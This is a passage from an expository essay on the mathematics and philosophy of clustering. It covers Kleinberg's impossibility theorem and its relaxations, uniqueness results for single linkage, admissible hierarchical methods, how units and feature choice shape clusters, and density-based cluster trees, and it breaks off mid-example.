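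For single linkage, the cost is the total length of the links. For the original twelve points, the cost is 15 with five groups and 6 with six groups. The ratio between these costs is 2.5, the largest for any number of groups, so six is the right number. After the gaps widen, the cost is 132 with two groups and 33 with three. That ratio is 4, so three is now the right number, and refined consistency allows the answer to change.

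Single linkage always satisfies refined consistency. With the number of groups fixed, it satisfies Kleinberg's original axiom, so its partition can change only when that number does. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also state that whenever the number changes, the new partition refines the old one. The twelve points are a counterexample, since the number of groups falls from six to three and a refinement cannot have fewer groups.

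K-means does not satisfy refined consistency in general. In one counterexample, the right number of groups is two both before and after a strengthening. Before it, one point belongs to a centre 1.4 away. The strengthening makes a different point the centre of the other group, and the first point switches to that group because the new centre is only 1.3 away.

K-means passes if the data meet two conditions:

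- Every point is at least α times as far from any other group's centre as from its own, with α greater than 5.3.
- No group is more than 1 + δ times as large as another, with δ at most 1/2.

No amount of separation would be enough under Kleinberg's original consistency axiom, because for any α the paper constructs data on which k-means violates it. Refined consistency therefore comes closer to explaining why k-means works well on data with clear groups. But a factor of 5.3 is demanding. If two groups on a line had centres 10 apart, every point between the centres would have to lie within 1.6 of one of them.

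The "right" number of clusters also depends on the cost function. For the six lizards, it is four under ordinary k-means and five under Cohen-Addad and colleagues' version, which requires each centre to be an actual lizard.

### Restricting the data

*Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) goes further and applies the axioms only to data whose groups have wide gaps between them. On such data, a version of k-means satisfies all three of Kleinberg's axioms, as does an adapted form of single linkage. By the paper's own account, the gaps must be very large. This guarantee is of little use to a biologist who is unsure whether two populations of lizards are separate species, because the biologist doesn't know whether there is such a gap between them.

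In some data, such as a road network or a circle of friends, only some pairs of points are directly connected, so the data can be represented as a graph with distances along its edges. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García prove that the impossibility still holds on every connected graph with at least three points, even if richness requires only that every partition into connected groups be possible. Kleinberg's theorem is the special case in which every pair has an edge.

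The contradiction disappears if different points can be at distance zero. A function can then group points whenever a chain of zero distances links them. Rescaling doesn't change zeros, a strengthening can neither break these chains nor create new ones between groups, and any partition is possible. Zero acts as a natural unit, much as a count of protons would. But this function ignores all other distances, so it is not much use for grouping things that are merely similar.

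### Objections to richness

Kłopotek and Kłopotek think richness is also a problem. People usually cluster a sample to learn about a larger population. A sample of n points can contain at most n groups, but a rich function may divide a sample of 2n points into more than n, so the first sample need not reveal the structure of the second. There are also too many partitions to check, since even ten points have 115,975, and with a rich function there may be no short cut to finding the best one. They construct a scoring rule under which the best partition of four points is {1, 3, 4}, {2}, but adding a fifth point changes it to {1, 4}, {2, 3, 5}.

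These examples show that some rich functions are useless, but not that richness is a bad requirement. Richness only requires that every partition be possible. A rich function can still strongly favour a few large groups, and single linkage with a suitable stopping rule is both rich and quick to compute.

Their remedy is to cap the number of groups and to replace consistency with *centric consistency*, which covers only changes that pull all the points of a group towards its centre by the same factor. These requirements and scale-invariance can all be satisfied at once. When they applied such a contraction to the eight simulated clusters, the test still indicated eight. A uniform contraction can't create new halves inside a group, but centric consistency doesn't cover changes that move groups apart.

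### Do the compatible axioms select a method?

The contradiction can be avoided, so Kleinberg's theorem does not show that clustering is incoherent. A realist about natural categories might also hope that only one method would satisfy a good set of axioms.

Zadeh and Ben-David's *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2009) comes closest to this. It lets the user fix the number of groups, k, and weakens richness to require only that every partition into k groups be possible. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García note that the axioms can then be satisfied together. Zadeh and Ben-David prove that single linkage is the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms of this kind. They had to add a property to Kleinberg's three axioms because sum-of-pairs, which minimises the total distance within groups, also satisfies those three for fixed k. Single linkage is therefore appropriate for users who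 also want the added property. The theorem gives no reason to want it, and somebody who prefers compact groups to long chains has a reason not to.

Quality scores leave even more room. Ackerman and Ben-David offer a second score, *Weakest Link*, which also satisfies all four of their axioms. It finds the longest hop that one has to make when travelling between members of the same group, always by the easiest route through that group, and divides it by the shortest distance between groups. Lower is again better. The two scores disagree about how to divide the lizards in two:

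| Partition | Relative Margin | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C, D, E, F} | **0.35** | 1.25 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 0.39 | 1.67 |
| {A, B, C, D, E}, {F} | 0.43 | **0.80** |

Weakest Link ranks the partition that single linkage returned first. Relative Margin ranks it last of the three, and its top choice is a partition that neither single linkage nor k-means returned. Neither score depends on the units or the lizards' names, and both respond correctly to every strengthening. The rankings differ because Relative Margin measures closeness to a representative, while Weakest Link measures the gaps in a chain, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either.

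Adding axioms until only one score remained would require an independent definition of a correct clustering to test the additions against. Ackerman and Ben-David acknowledge that no such definition exists, and settle for axioms that familiar measures satisfy and obviously unsuitable ones fail. According to *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022), other researchers have stopped treating the properties as requirements for every method and now use them to classify methods. A user can then look up which methods give the same clustering when groups move apart, or which can set the number of groups automatically, but still has to decide which properties matter for the task.

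## Does the impossibility disappear when the output is a hierarchy?

Kleinberg's contradiction arises because a clustering function can't return both a partition and a refinement of it. A hierarchy can contain both. The lizards' hierarchy, for example, contains the partition {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F} and the coarser partition {A, B, C, D, E}, {F}.

Nesting also deals with the main objection to the consistency axiom. In the twelve-point example, a hierarchy can keep the six pairs and add the three groups of four around them. If a strengthening instead splits a large group into two distinct halves, a hierarchy can keep the group and add the halves inside it.

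Researchers studying axioms for hierarchies initially looked for a set that only one method satisfies. More recently, some have asked what Kleinberg's own axioms allow when applied to hierarchies.

### Axioms that only single linkage satisfies

In their book *Mathematical Taxonomy* (1971), Nicholas Jardine and Robin Sibson listed axioms for hierarchical methods, and single linkage satisfied all of them. Carlsson and Mémoli (2008), in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg*, credit the book with a characterization of single linkage, which would mean that no other method satisfies them all. But according to Arias-Castro and Coda (2024), in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*, Jardine and Sibson said only that they knew of no other method that did.

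Carlsson and Mémoli give a uniqueness theorem with a short proof. Their hierarchies also record the height at which points merge, which for single linkage is the length of the link that joins them. They require three things of a method:

- If a data set has only two points, these merge at a height equal to the distance between them.
- In any data set, nothing merges below the smallest distance.
- Suppose one sends every point of a data set to a point of another data set without lengthening any distance. Points that share a cluster at some height must then land in the same cluster at that height. This is *functoriality*, a term from the branch of mathematics called category theory.

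The lizards illustrate the proof that only single linkage meets these conditions. At height 3, single linkage has the groups {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {F}. Any method that meets the conditions must group together at least the lizards that single linkage does. For example, C and D are 3 apart, so one can map a data set of two points, also 3 apart, onto them. The two points share a cluster at height 3, so C and D must as well. The same argument applies to every other link of length 3 or less.

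The method can't join any more lizards either. Collapsing each of the three groups into a single point leaves gaps of 4 and 5 between neighbouring points and lengthens no distance. The smallest distance is now 4, so no points can merge by height 3. If the method had put B and C in the same cluster at that height, it would also have to put the points they collapse into in the same cluster, which it can't do.

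This proof relies mainly on functoriality, which complete linkage violates. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members. Suppose P and R are 3 apart, Q and R are 4 apart, and P and Q are 5 apart. P and R merge first, at height 3. If the distance between P and Q shrinks to 2, those two merge first, and R joins them only at height 4. P and R now merge later, although no distance has grown. Average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two groups, also violates functoriality in this example.

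The theorem also depends on allowing maps that send several points to one. *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) varies which maps functoriality covers. If the maps must keep different points distinct, other methods qualify, including some that take account of how densely the points are packed. One such method runs single linkage but breaks up any cluster with fewer than, say, three members. At height 3 it would keep {C, D, E} and separate A from B. Collapsing D and E into one point would leave that cluster with only two members, so it would be broken up, and the method therefore fails the original condition. If functoriality covers only maps that preserve all distances, it requires only that the names of the points not matter, and almost any method passes.

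So single linkage is unique only if we accept that a group of points may be collapsed into one without affecting how the rest cluster. This substantial assumption makes the method insensitive to density, so a thin chain of intermediate points can join two dense groups. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, note that practitioners usually choose complete or average linkage, even though single linkage has the best theoretical properties.

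The same paper presents the uniqueness theorem as a relaxation of Kleinberg's. Arias-Castro and Coda find the connection unclear, because the axioms do not closely mirror his. They have a point, since functoriality compares data sets of different sizes and only constrains what happens when distances shrink or stay the same, while a strengthening also lengthens distances between groups. The theorem shows that hierarchies can satisfy attractive axioms, but it does not establish what happens to Kleinberg's axioms when the output is a hierarchy.

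### Kleinberg's axioms for hierarchies

Kuroda and colleagues address that question directly. Their hierarchies have no heights, and their axioms only compare outputs for the same set of at least four points. A hierarchy *contains* a partition if every group of the partition is one of its clusters. They call a hierarchical method *admissible* if it has four properties:

- *Scale-invariance*: the same as Kleinberg's, with a hierarchy as the output.
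- *Partition richness*: for every partition, there are distances for which the hierarchy contains it.
- *Partition consistency*: if the hierarchy contains a partition, it still contains it after any strengthening of that partition.
- *Permutation invariance*: renaming the points renames the clusters in the same way and changes nothing else.

Partition consistency preserves every partition in the hierarchy but allows other clusters to appear or disappear. Richness is weaker than Kleinberg's version because the desired partition need only be one of several in the hierarchy. It still excludes the trivial method that always returns just the single points and the whole set. Together with scale-invariance and partition consistency, it also implies that, for any hierarchy, some distances make the method return all of that hierarchy's clusters, perhaps along with others.

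Single linkage is admissible if it merges all tied groups at once. The usual version merges two groups at a time, so if three points are all equally far apart, it has to join some pair first, and only the points' names or order can decide which. No method that always merges in pairs can therefore satisfy permutation invariance. Complete linkage has the same problem and the same remedy. Carlsson and Mémoli give an example of five points for which its usual version can produce three different hierarchies, depending on the order of the points.

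With this change, single linkage satisfies partition consistency because a strengthening breaks no links within clusters and creates none between them. It satisfied Kleinberg's axiom with a fixed distance limit for the same reason.

The other common linkage methods still fail. Suppose points 2 and 3 are 4 apart, point 1 is 6 from both of them, and point 4 is 8 from points 1 and 2 but only 5 from point 3. Complete linkage merges points 2 and 3, then adds point 1 at a distance of 6 because point 4 is 8 from that pair. Its hierarchy therefore contains the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4}.

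Shortening the distance between points 1 and 2 from 6 to 3 is a strengthening, so {1, 2, 3} should survive. But complete linkage now merges 1 and 2 first. Point 3 is 6 from the farther member of that group and only 5 from point 4, so it joins point 4 and the cluster {1, 2, 3} disappears.

The other methods fail on the same example if the distance between points 3 and 4 is slightly shorter. *Centroid linkage* compares the means of the groups. *Median linkage* does too, but gives the two parts of a merged group equal weight whatever their sizes. *Ward linkage* merges the groups whose union least increases the sum of squared distances to the group means. For these three methods, the numbers are squared distances, and for Ward they are twice the increase in that sum.

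| Method | 3 to 4 | Before: {2, 3} to 1 | Before: {2, 3} to 4 | After: {1, 2} to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Centroid and median | 4.1 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.25 |
| Ward | 4.1 | 6.67 | 6.73 | 5.67 |

In every row, {2, 3} is closer to point 1 than to point 4 before the change, so {1, 2, 3} forms. Afterwards, point 3 is closer to point 4 than to {1, 2}, so {1, 2, 3} doesn't form.

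### Local and global separation

Kuroda and colleagues prove that uncountably many methods besides single linkage are admissible, so even an infinite numbered list could not include them all. Many of these methods accept every set of points that is far enough from the rest.

"Far enough" has two versions. *Global separation* is the longest distance inside the set divided by the shortest distance from any member to any outsider. *Local separation* uses a separate ratio for each member, its longest distance to another member divided by its shortest distance to an outsider, and takes the largest. In either version, the set is a cluster if the result is below a chosen *margin*, a number greater than 0 and at most 1. The margin can differ for clusters of different sizes, and a smaller margin is more demanding. The whole data set and each single point always count as clusters.

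These clusters are always nested. Suppose two of them overlapped without either containing the other. Let x belong to both, y only to the first and z only to the second. Because the first is a cluster, x must be closer to y than to z, and because the second is a cluster, x must be closer to z than to y, which is a contradiction. Scale-invariance holds because rescaling cancels out of the ratios, and partition consistency holds because strengthening a cluster can only lower its ratio.

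The paper compares the methods on five points with these distances, which do not obey the triangle inequality:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **3** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| **5** | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Single linkage joins points 1 and 2 at distance 1, then adds point 3 at distance 2, point 5 at distance 3, and point 4 at distance 4. Every link goes through point 1. The resulting clusters, apart from the single points and the whole set, have the following ratios.

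| Cluster | Local ratio | Global ratio |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4/5 | 4/3 |
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | 6/5 | 3/2 |

For {1, 2, 3}, the longest internal distance is 4, between points 2 and 3, and the shortest distance to an outside point is 3, between points 1 and 5. The global ratio is therefore 4/3. But point 2 is at most 4 from the other members and at least 5 from any outside point, so its ratio is 4/5. Point 3 has the same ratio and point 1 has a lower one, so the local ratio is 4/5.

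With a margin of 1, local separation therefore finds {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, while global separation finds only {1, 2}. With a margin of 1/2, global separation finds nothing, because the ratio for {1, 2} is exactly 1/2 and must be below the margin. All four methods satisfy the axioms. On any data, a cluster that passes the global test also passes the local one with the same margin, and single linkage finds every cluster that passes the local test.

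### Which clusters must a method find?

The axioms still force some agreement among the many methods they allow. Kuroda and colleagues prove that every admissible method has a margin for each cluster size and finds every cluster whose global ratio is below the margin for its size. They call these clusters the method's *backbone*.

The proof resembles Kleinberg's use of forcing pairs. Suppose some admissible method returns a hierarchy containing {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} for the original lizards. A and B are 1 apart, and the longest distance between the two groups is 15, from A to F. Consider a second batch of six lizards in which A and B are 0.5 apart and the others are at least 10 from both, so the global ratio of {A, B} is at most 0.05. Multiplying the distances by 1.8 puts A and B 0.9 apart and the others at least 18 from them. A and B are then closer together than in the original batch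 and further from the rest.

The distances among C, D, E and F may have changed in either direction. This takes two steps to handle:

1. Start from the original table and shorten whichever of these distances need shortening. This strengthens the partition {A, B}, {C, D, E, F}, so the hierarchy still contains {A, B}.
2. Every hierarchy contains the single points, so it also contains the partition {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E}, {F}. Lengthening distances among C, D, E and F strengthens this partition, as do the changes to the distances involving A and B. {A, B} therefore survives these changes too.

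By scale-invariance, the method must also find {A, B} in the table as it was before the distances were multiplied by 1.8. The same argument works for any ratio below 1/15 and, because the points' names don't matter, for any other pair among six points. For larger clusters, richness guarantees a suitable starting table. The margin is the shortest distance inside the cluster in that table, divided by the longest distance from the cluster to the rest.

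The theorem extends to any finite collection of admissible methods. If a cluster's ratio is below the smallest of their margins for clusters of that size, every method in the collection finds it. Ten people using ten different admissible methods will therefore agree on any cluster that is separated enough. The margins may depend on the number of points, however, so a ratio that is low enough for ten points may not be low enough for a thousand.

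This does not extend to all admissible methods at once. Suppose two points are a millimetre apart and every other point is a kilometre from both. Their global ratio is one millionth, so global separation with a margin of one millionth, which is an admissible method, does not count the pair as a cluster. A small enough margin excludes any other cluster in the same way, so only the single points and the whole set appear in the output of every admissible method.

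Someone might define an "obvious" cluster as one that every reasonable method finds. If every admissible method counts as reasonable, there are no obvious clusters. If only the methods on a given finite list count, some clusters are obvious, but how well separated they must be depends on the list.

It would be odd for a method not to group two points that are a million times closer to each other than to anything else, and an additional axiom rules such methods out. When distances already form a hierarchy, as with the time since two species last shared an ancestor, the axiom requires a method to return exactly that hierarchy. Lions and tigers, for example, share a more recent ancestor with each other than with wolves, so both are equally far from wolves. Such distances are *ultrametric*, which means that no two points are further apart than the larger of their distances to any third point.

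Every admissible method that satisfies this axiom finds all clusters with a global ratio below 1. For any such cluster, one can construct ultrametric distances in which it is one of the nested groups, and the actual distances are a strengthening of those distances. The method must find the cluster from the ultrametric distances, and therefore also from the actual ones. Single linkage satisfies the axiom, and so do local and global separation with a margin of 1.

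Requiring that only the order of the distances matters has the same effect. One could then replace the smallest distance with 10, the next with 100, the next with 1,000, and so on, without changing the output. Each distance is now at most a tenth of any larger one, and using a base larger than 10 makes that ratio as small as one likes. The requirement makes sense for a wine taster's scores, which may not mean much beyond their order, but a zoologist measuring with a ruler has less reason to accept it.

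With either addition, every method does have to include any group that reaches a fixed degree of separation. But this requirement may resolve few disagreements between methods. Only two groups of lizards, {A, B} and {D, E}, have a global ratio below 1. Single linkage and k-means cut the row in different places, one between C and D and the other between E and F, and none of the groups these cuts produce is in the backbone.

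Kuroda and colleagues also counted the clusters in four standard data sets, leaving out the single points and the whole set.

| Data | Points | Global separation, margin 1 | Single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 149 | 42 | 145 |
| Wines | 178 | 43 | 176 |
| Breast tumours | 569 | 107 | 567 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,797 | 426 | 1,795 |

The backbone has 19% to 29% as many clusters as single linkage finds. But the table doesn't give their sizes, and any two points that are each other's nearest neighbours pass the global test. Many of the 42 iris clusters may just be pairs of similar flowers, which wouldn't help much to identify species.

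### Clusters that cannot coexist

If admissible methods differed only in how many clusters they found, one could combine their outputs into a single more detailed hierarchy. But some of their clusters overlap in ways that no hierarchy allows. Take four points with these distances:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| **2** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **3** | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
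| **4** | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Single linkage joins points 2 and 3, then adds point 1 because it is only a distance of 3 from point 2. The resulting cluster is {1, 2, 3}.

Another admissible method, which Bryant and Berry devised in 2001, finds {2, 3, 4} instead. For two members of a possible cluster and one outsider, it subtracts the distance between the members from the outsider's distance to the nearer member. The set is a *stable cluster* if, for every way of dividing it in two and every choice of outsiders, the average of these differences is positive over pairs with one member on each side. The only outsider to {2, 3, 4} is point 1, and the three possible divisions give averages of 0.5, 4 and 2.5, so the set is stable. The set {1, 2, 3} is not stable, because separating point 1 from the other two gives an average of −2.5.

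The clusters {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two points, but neither contains the other, so no hierarchical method can find every cluster that either method finds. The disagreement is similar to the one about the lizards. Point 1 is close to one member of {2, 3}, while point 4 is moderately close to both, and the axioms don't determine which matters more.

Raising every distance to some power before looking for stable clusters produces another admissible method for each power. Kuroda and colleagues prove that any two of these methods conflict on some data. One can extend any admissible method until adding more clusters would violate an axiom, but there are uncountably many of these maximal methods that conflict with one another. Nobody has yet described one explicitly.

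### Getting back to one partition

Some tasks require a single partition. A zoologist who has to report how many species she caught, for example, must choose a level of the hierarchy. A hierarchical method combined with a rule for choosing the level is a clustering function, so Kleinberg's theorem applies, and no such combination can satisfy all three of his original axioms.

Carlsson and Mémoli suggest looking for partitions that persist over a large range of heights, although what counts as large, they add, depends on the problem. In the example with six pairs of points, single linkage keeps the pairs separate from height 1 to 9 and then merges everything. After the gaps widen, it produces the six pairs from 1 to 9 and three groups of four from 9 to 99. Choosing the partition that lasts longest would therefore change the answer from six groups to three, which violates Kleinberg's consistency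 axiom.

The rule also works only if some partition stands out. Here none does, because single linkage merges the lizards at heights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, so every partition before the final single cluster lasts for exactly one centimetre.

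## How much do clusters depend on features, metric and scale?

The lizards merged at even steps of one centimetre only because the zoologist used differences in length as the distances. She could have compared the lengths in another way, or measured something else. Kleinberg's scale-invariance does little to limit the effect of such choices, because it only covers multiplying every distance by the same number. When objects have two or more measurements, changing the units of one can lengthen some distances and leave others unchanged.

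### Changing one unit

Suppose a vet records how many kilograms heavier each of four dogs is than the lightest, and how many years older each is than the youngest. This gives the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). She then doubles the first coordinate, which is roughly the effect of switching from kilograms to pounds.

| Two dogs with | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| the same age, different weights | 2 | 4 |
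| the same weight, different ages | 3 | 3 |
| different weights and ages | 3.6 | 5 |

With k = 2, single linkage initially pairs the dogs of the same age, because they are only 2 apart. After the doubling, dogs of the same weight are closest, so it pairs those instead. K-means makes the same switch, because the doubling raises the sum of squares for pairing by age from 4 to 16, while the sum for pairing by weight stays at 9. The two methods agree both before and after the doubling, so the change comes entirely from the unit of weight.

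Kleinberg's axioms permit this because doubling one coordinate doesn't rescale all distances equally. It also doesn't strengthen the pairing by age, since it lengthens the distances within those pairs.

The usual remedy is to *standardise* each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The result is then the same whether the vet uses kilograms or pounds. The dogs' weights have a mean and standard deviation of 1, and their ages have a mean and standard deviation of 1.5, so the points become (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). These are the corners of a square, so pairing the dogs by age is now exactly as good as pairing them by weight.

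It is also a decision about how much each variable should count. For these dogs, it makes a 2-kilogram difference in weight count as much as a 3-year difference in age. Adding a Great Dane would raise the standard deviation of weight, so the other dogs would count as more alike in weight than before.

The iris data show that this matters in practice. All four measurements are in centimetres, so there are no units to reconcile, but petal length has about four times the standard deviation of sepal width and therefore dominates the distances. K-means with three groups gives these results:

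| Measurements used | Flowers matching the botanists' species |
|---|---|
| All four, in centimetres | 134 of 150 |
| All four, standardised | 125 of 150 |
| Petal length and width only, in centimetres | 144 of 150 |

Standardising makes the match worse because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks petal length, the most informative variable. Petal length varies so much mostly because of differences between species, which account for 94% of its variance, compared with 40% for sepal width. But we can know this only from the botanists' labels, which a clustering program doesn't have. According to Hennig, decisions about standardising, transforming variables and defining distances have no single best answer, because they depend on what the clusters are for.

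Transforming even a single variable can change the clusters. The zoologist might decide that lizards of 10 and 11 centimetres differ as much as lizards of 20 and 22, since the second lizard in each pair is 10% longer than the first. She would then use the logarithms of the lengths. On this scale, the widest gap is between B and C, at 11 and 15 centimetres, and no longer between E and F, at 20 and 25. Single linkage and k-means gave different two-cluster partitions before, but with logarithms they both produce {A, B}, {C, D, E, F}, which matches neither of the earlier results. Ratios are sensible for studying growth, but centimetres are better for working out which cages the lizards fit into.

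### Choosing what to measure

People have to choose what to measure before they can choose units. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a space with a dimension for every characteristic that an object can have. A robin is a point in this "thingspace", with coordinates for its mass, volume, colour, DNA and so on. Other robins are very close to it, sparrows and pigeons form clusters nearby, and penguins are further out. Yudkowsky thinks that this structure exists before the category "bird", which people form by observing it.

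Distances in thingspace still depend on choices. Yudkowsky includes mass, volume and density, and acknowledges that this is redundant, since any two determine the third. The redundancy is harmless in a description, but a distance computed from all three counts the same difference more than once. He places the birds at distances that match human judgements of similarity as closely as possible, so the picture can't show that the clusters would exist without those judgements. Including every possible property wouldn't help either, because by the ugly duckling theorem every pair of things would then be equally similar.

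Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about the philosophy of language, develops the idea in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). His main example is the dolphin, which resembles fish in its fins and streamlined shape but resembles other mammals in most other respects. He compares it to the point [1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2], which is close to [1, 2, 2, 1] in its first two coordinates and to [8, 9, 9, 10] in its last two. If the first two coordinates describe adaptations to water, [1, 2, 2, 1] represents fish and [8, 9, 9, 10] represents mammals.

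| Coordinates compared | Distance to "fish" | Distance to "mammals" |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Last two | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| All four | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| All four, with the first two enlarged by a fifth | 11.6 | 11.7 |

With all four coordinates, the dolphin is closer to the mammals, but enlarging the first two by a fifth is enough to reverse this.

Davis concludes that our values may determine which dimensions we pay attention to, but that the structure we find in those dimensions "depends on the territory, not your values." A sailor and a biologist can group dolphins differently without either being wrong, because they are interested in different features, but neither can group them however they like. Someone who knows that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins, but would be wrong to predict that they lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do.

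He also explains why redefining a word doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose people call the objects in a cluster around [1, 2, 3] Foos, and someone extends the word to cover an equally large cluster around [2, 4, 6]. If she then sees a Foo whose first coordinate is 2 and guesses the other two from the new label alone, her best guess is their average over both clusters, 3 and 4.5. To predict 4 and 6, she still has to distinguish the two clusters, even if she calls the objects in both Foos.

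This is convincing about prediction, but Davis's division between values and facts is too simple for clustering. The vet had already chosen weight and age as her features, but the groups still depended on whether she used kilograms or pounds. Choosing a subspace therefore doesn't settle which clusters are in it, because they also depend on the distances, the method and the level of detail. The code Davis published in 2021 to score categories requires the user to supply the metric.

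A weaker claim holds up, which is that how well a category predicts is a matter of fact once somebody has said what they want to predict and how they will score errors. Davis gives an example that uses no distances. Suppose that two thirds of all jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. A job seeker who knows the title then also knows whether the pay is high or low, which is 0.92 bits of information. If companies give grand titles to half of the badly paid jobs, the figure falls to 0.25 bits. It depends only on how often each combination of pay and title occurs, so changing the units cannot alter it.

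### Are some features better than others?

Someone might still say that the choice between classifying animals by visible features, such as fins, and classifying them by ancestry is a matter of taste. In June 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued on Twitter that dolphins are fish. He wanted "fish" to mean all swimming creatures, because swimming is the kind of feature people notice. Classifying strictly by ancestry would also have the odd result that frogs, birds and humans are fish, because they too descend from the last common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish.

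In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021), Davis agrees that a short word for swimming creatures would be useful, but also defends the narrower meaning. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) gives his longer argument. An animal's genome influences all its other features, so closely related animals tend to resemble each other even in ways that nobody has checked. Grouping dolphins with mammals lets us predict that they are warm-blooded, have eyelids and nurse their young. It also lets a biologist who has counted one dolphin's bones make a good guess about the next dolphin's. The category "finned animals that swim" lets us predict much less beyond its definition. Davis says that relatives cluster in a "thicker" subspace, meaning one with more dimensions.

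This shows that feature choices are not all equally good for someone who wants to predict many things. The mammal grouping also doesn't depend on a prior interest in ancestry, since Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish in the fourth century BC, before anyone knew about evolution. But to count dimensions, somebody has to decide whether "breathes air", "has lungs" and "comes to the surface" are three features or one. Davis himself writes that there are no pre-existing features in the world, and that assuming a space at the outset skips most of the problem.

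Soares replied that he had been partly joking and largely agreed with the counterarguments, though he still finds the modern definition of fish awkward. He and Davis don't seem to disagree about any fact about dolphins. Biologists have had a more serious version of this dispute. *Pheneticists* classify organisms by observable characteristics and ignore ancestry, while *cladists* classify them by ancestry. Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson's 2009 draft of *Clustering: Science or Art?* argues that no general test of clustering methods could settle the biologists' dispute, even in principle, because the two camps disagree about which question a classification should answer.

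### How many clusters are there?

Even with fixed features and distances, the number of clusters depends on the scale at which one looks. Among the 150 irises, petals are 1.0 to 1.9 centimetres long in *Iris setosa*, 3.0 to 5.1 in *versicolor* and 4.5 to 6.9 in *virginica*. No flower has petals between 1.9 and 3.0 centimetres long, but the ranges for *versicolor* and *virginica* overlap.

Single linkage on all four measurements therefore finds two obvious groups, the 50 setosas and the 100 other flowers. When set to find three, it splits off two unusually large virginicas and leaves the other 98 versicolors and virginicas together, which is why it matched only 68% of the botanists' labels. K-means doesn't need a gap between groups, so it can divide the overlapping versicolors and virginicas, and it gets much closer to the three species.

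It would be hard to argue from these measurements alone that the right number is three. Biologists often define species by which organisms can interbreed, and this data set doesn't include that information. Hennig points out that clusters may also exist at the level of subspecies, genera or families, so a researcher looking for species has to say how similar members of a species must be and how separate different species must be.

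### Clusters as peaks in a population

Statisticians have a definition of clusters that seems to avoid many of these choices. They treat the data as a sample from a larger population and define clusters by the population's *density*, meaning how common each combination of measurements is. For example, the density of lengths among all lizards is high around common lengths and low around rare ones.

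The density is like a landscape, with hills where objects are common and valleys where they are rare. If water floods the landscape up to some level, the hilltops above the water form islands. John Hartigan proposed in 1975 that these islands are the clusters. As the water falls, the islands grow and merge, and new ones may appear. The islands at all levels form a hierarchy, which statisticians call the *cluster tree*.

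Arias-Castro and Qiao (2021), in *Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow*, give an example of a density over one measurement with two peaks. The density is 0.28 at the lower peak, 0.40 at the higher one and 0.03 at the lowest point between them. If clusters are the connected regions where the density exceeds a chosen level, there is one cluster at levels below 0.03, there are two between 0.03 and 0.28, and only the one around the higher peak remains above 0.28. They call the choice of level "rather unclear", and Hartigan recommended looking at the whole tree, which shows the clusters at every level. At any given level, objects where the density is lower belong to no cluster, so the tree doesn't directly provide a partition of the population.

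Arias-Castro and Coda derive this tree from axioms. They start with a terraced landscape, made up of regions that each have a constant density, and require three things of a cluster:

- It is connected, and its parts must touch along more than a corner or an edge of lower dimension.
- It doesn't split a region of constant density.
- Its least dense part is denser than any neighbouring region outside it.

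They prove that all the sets that meet these conditions fit into a single hierarchy. Suppose two of them, C and D, overlapped but neither contained the other. Because C is connected, some path within C leads from the overlap to a part of C outside D. The first region on this path outside D must be less dense than everything in D, so the lowest density in C is below the lowest density in D. The same argument with C and D swapped shows the reverse, which is a contradiction.

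The most detailed tree that satisfies the axioms is therefore unique, and it is Hartigan's tree provided that touching regions share a proper border. Arias-Castro and Coda extend the result to smooth densities by approximating them with finer and finer steps. This result is much stronger than the one for admissible methods in the previous section, since those methods can return clusters that no single hierarchy could contain. It also excludes k-means, which can split a region of constant density or return a cluster in two separate pieces.

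Finding the tree from a sample is harder. Hartigan showed in 1981 that single linkage doesn't reliably recover it when each data point has more than one measurement, according to Eldridge, Belkin and Wang's *Beyond Hartigan Consistency* (2015). They prove that a more robust version does converge to the tree as the sample grows. But Arias-Castro and Coda note that the sample size needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements per point, unless the data have some simpler structure.

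### The same population with one peak or two

The cluster tree solves the vet's problem with units. If she doubles all the dogs' weights, the density curve becomes twice as wide and half as high, but the same clusters appear in the same order as the density threshold falls. Standardising doesn't change the tree either.

Changing to a logarithmic or other nonlinear scale is different, because it stretches some ranges of values more than others. Density is the share of the population per unit of measurement, so it falls where the scale is stretched and rises where it is squeezed.

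Suppose that a large group of students will take an exam, and let x be the logarithm of each student's odds of passing. A student with even odds has x = 0. Suppose also that x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, the familiar bell curve with a single peak at 0. The *logistic function* turns each x into the probability of passing:

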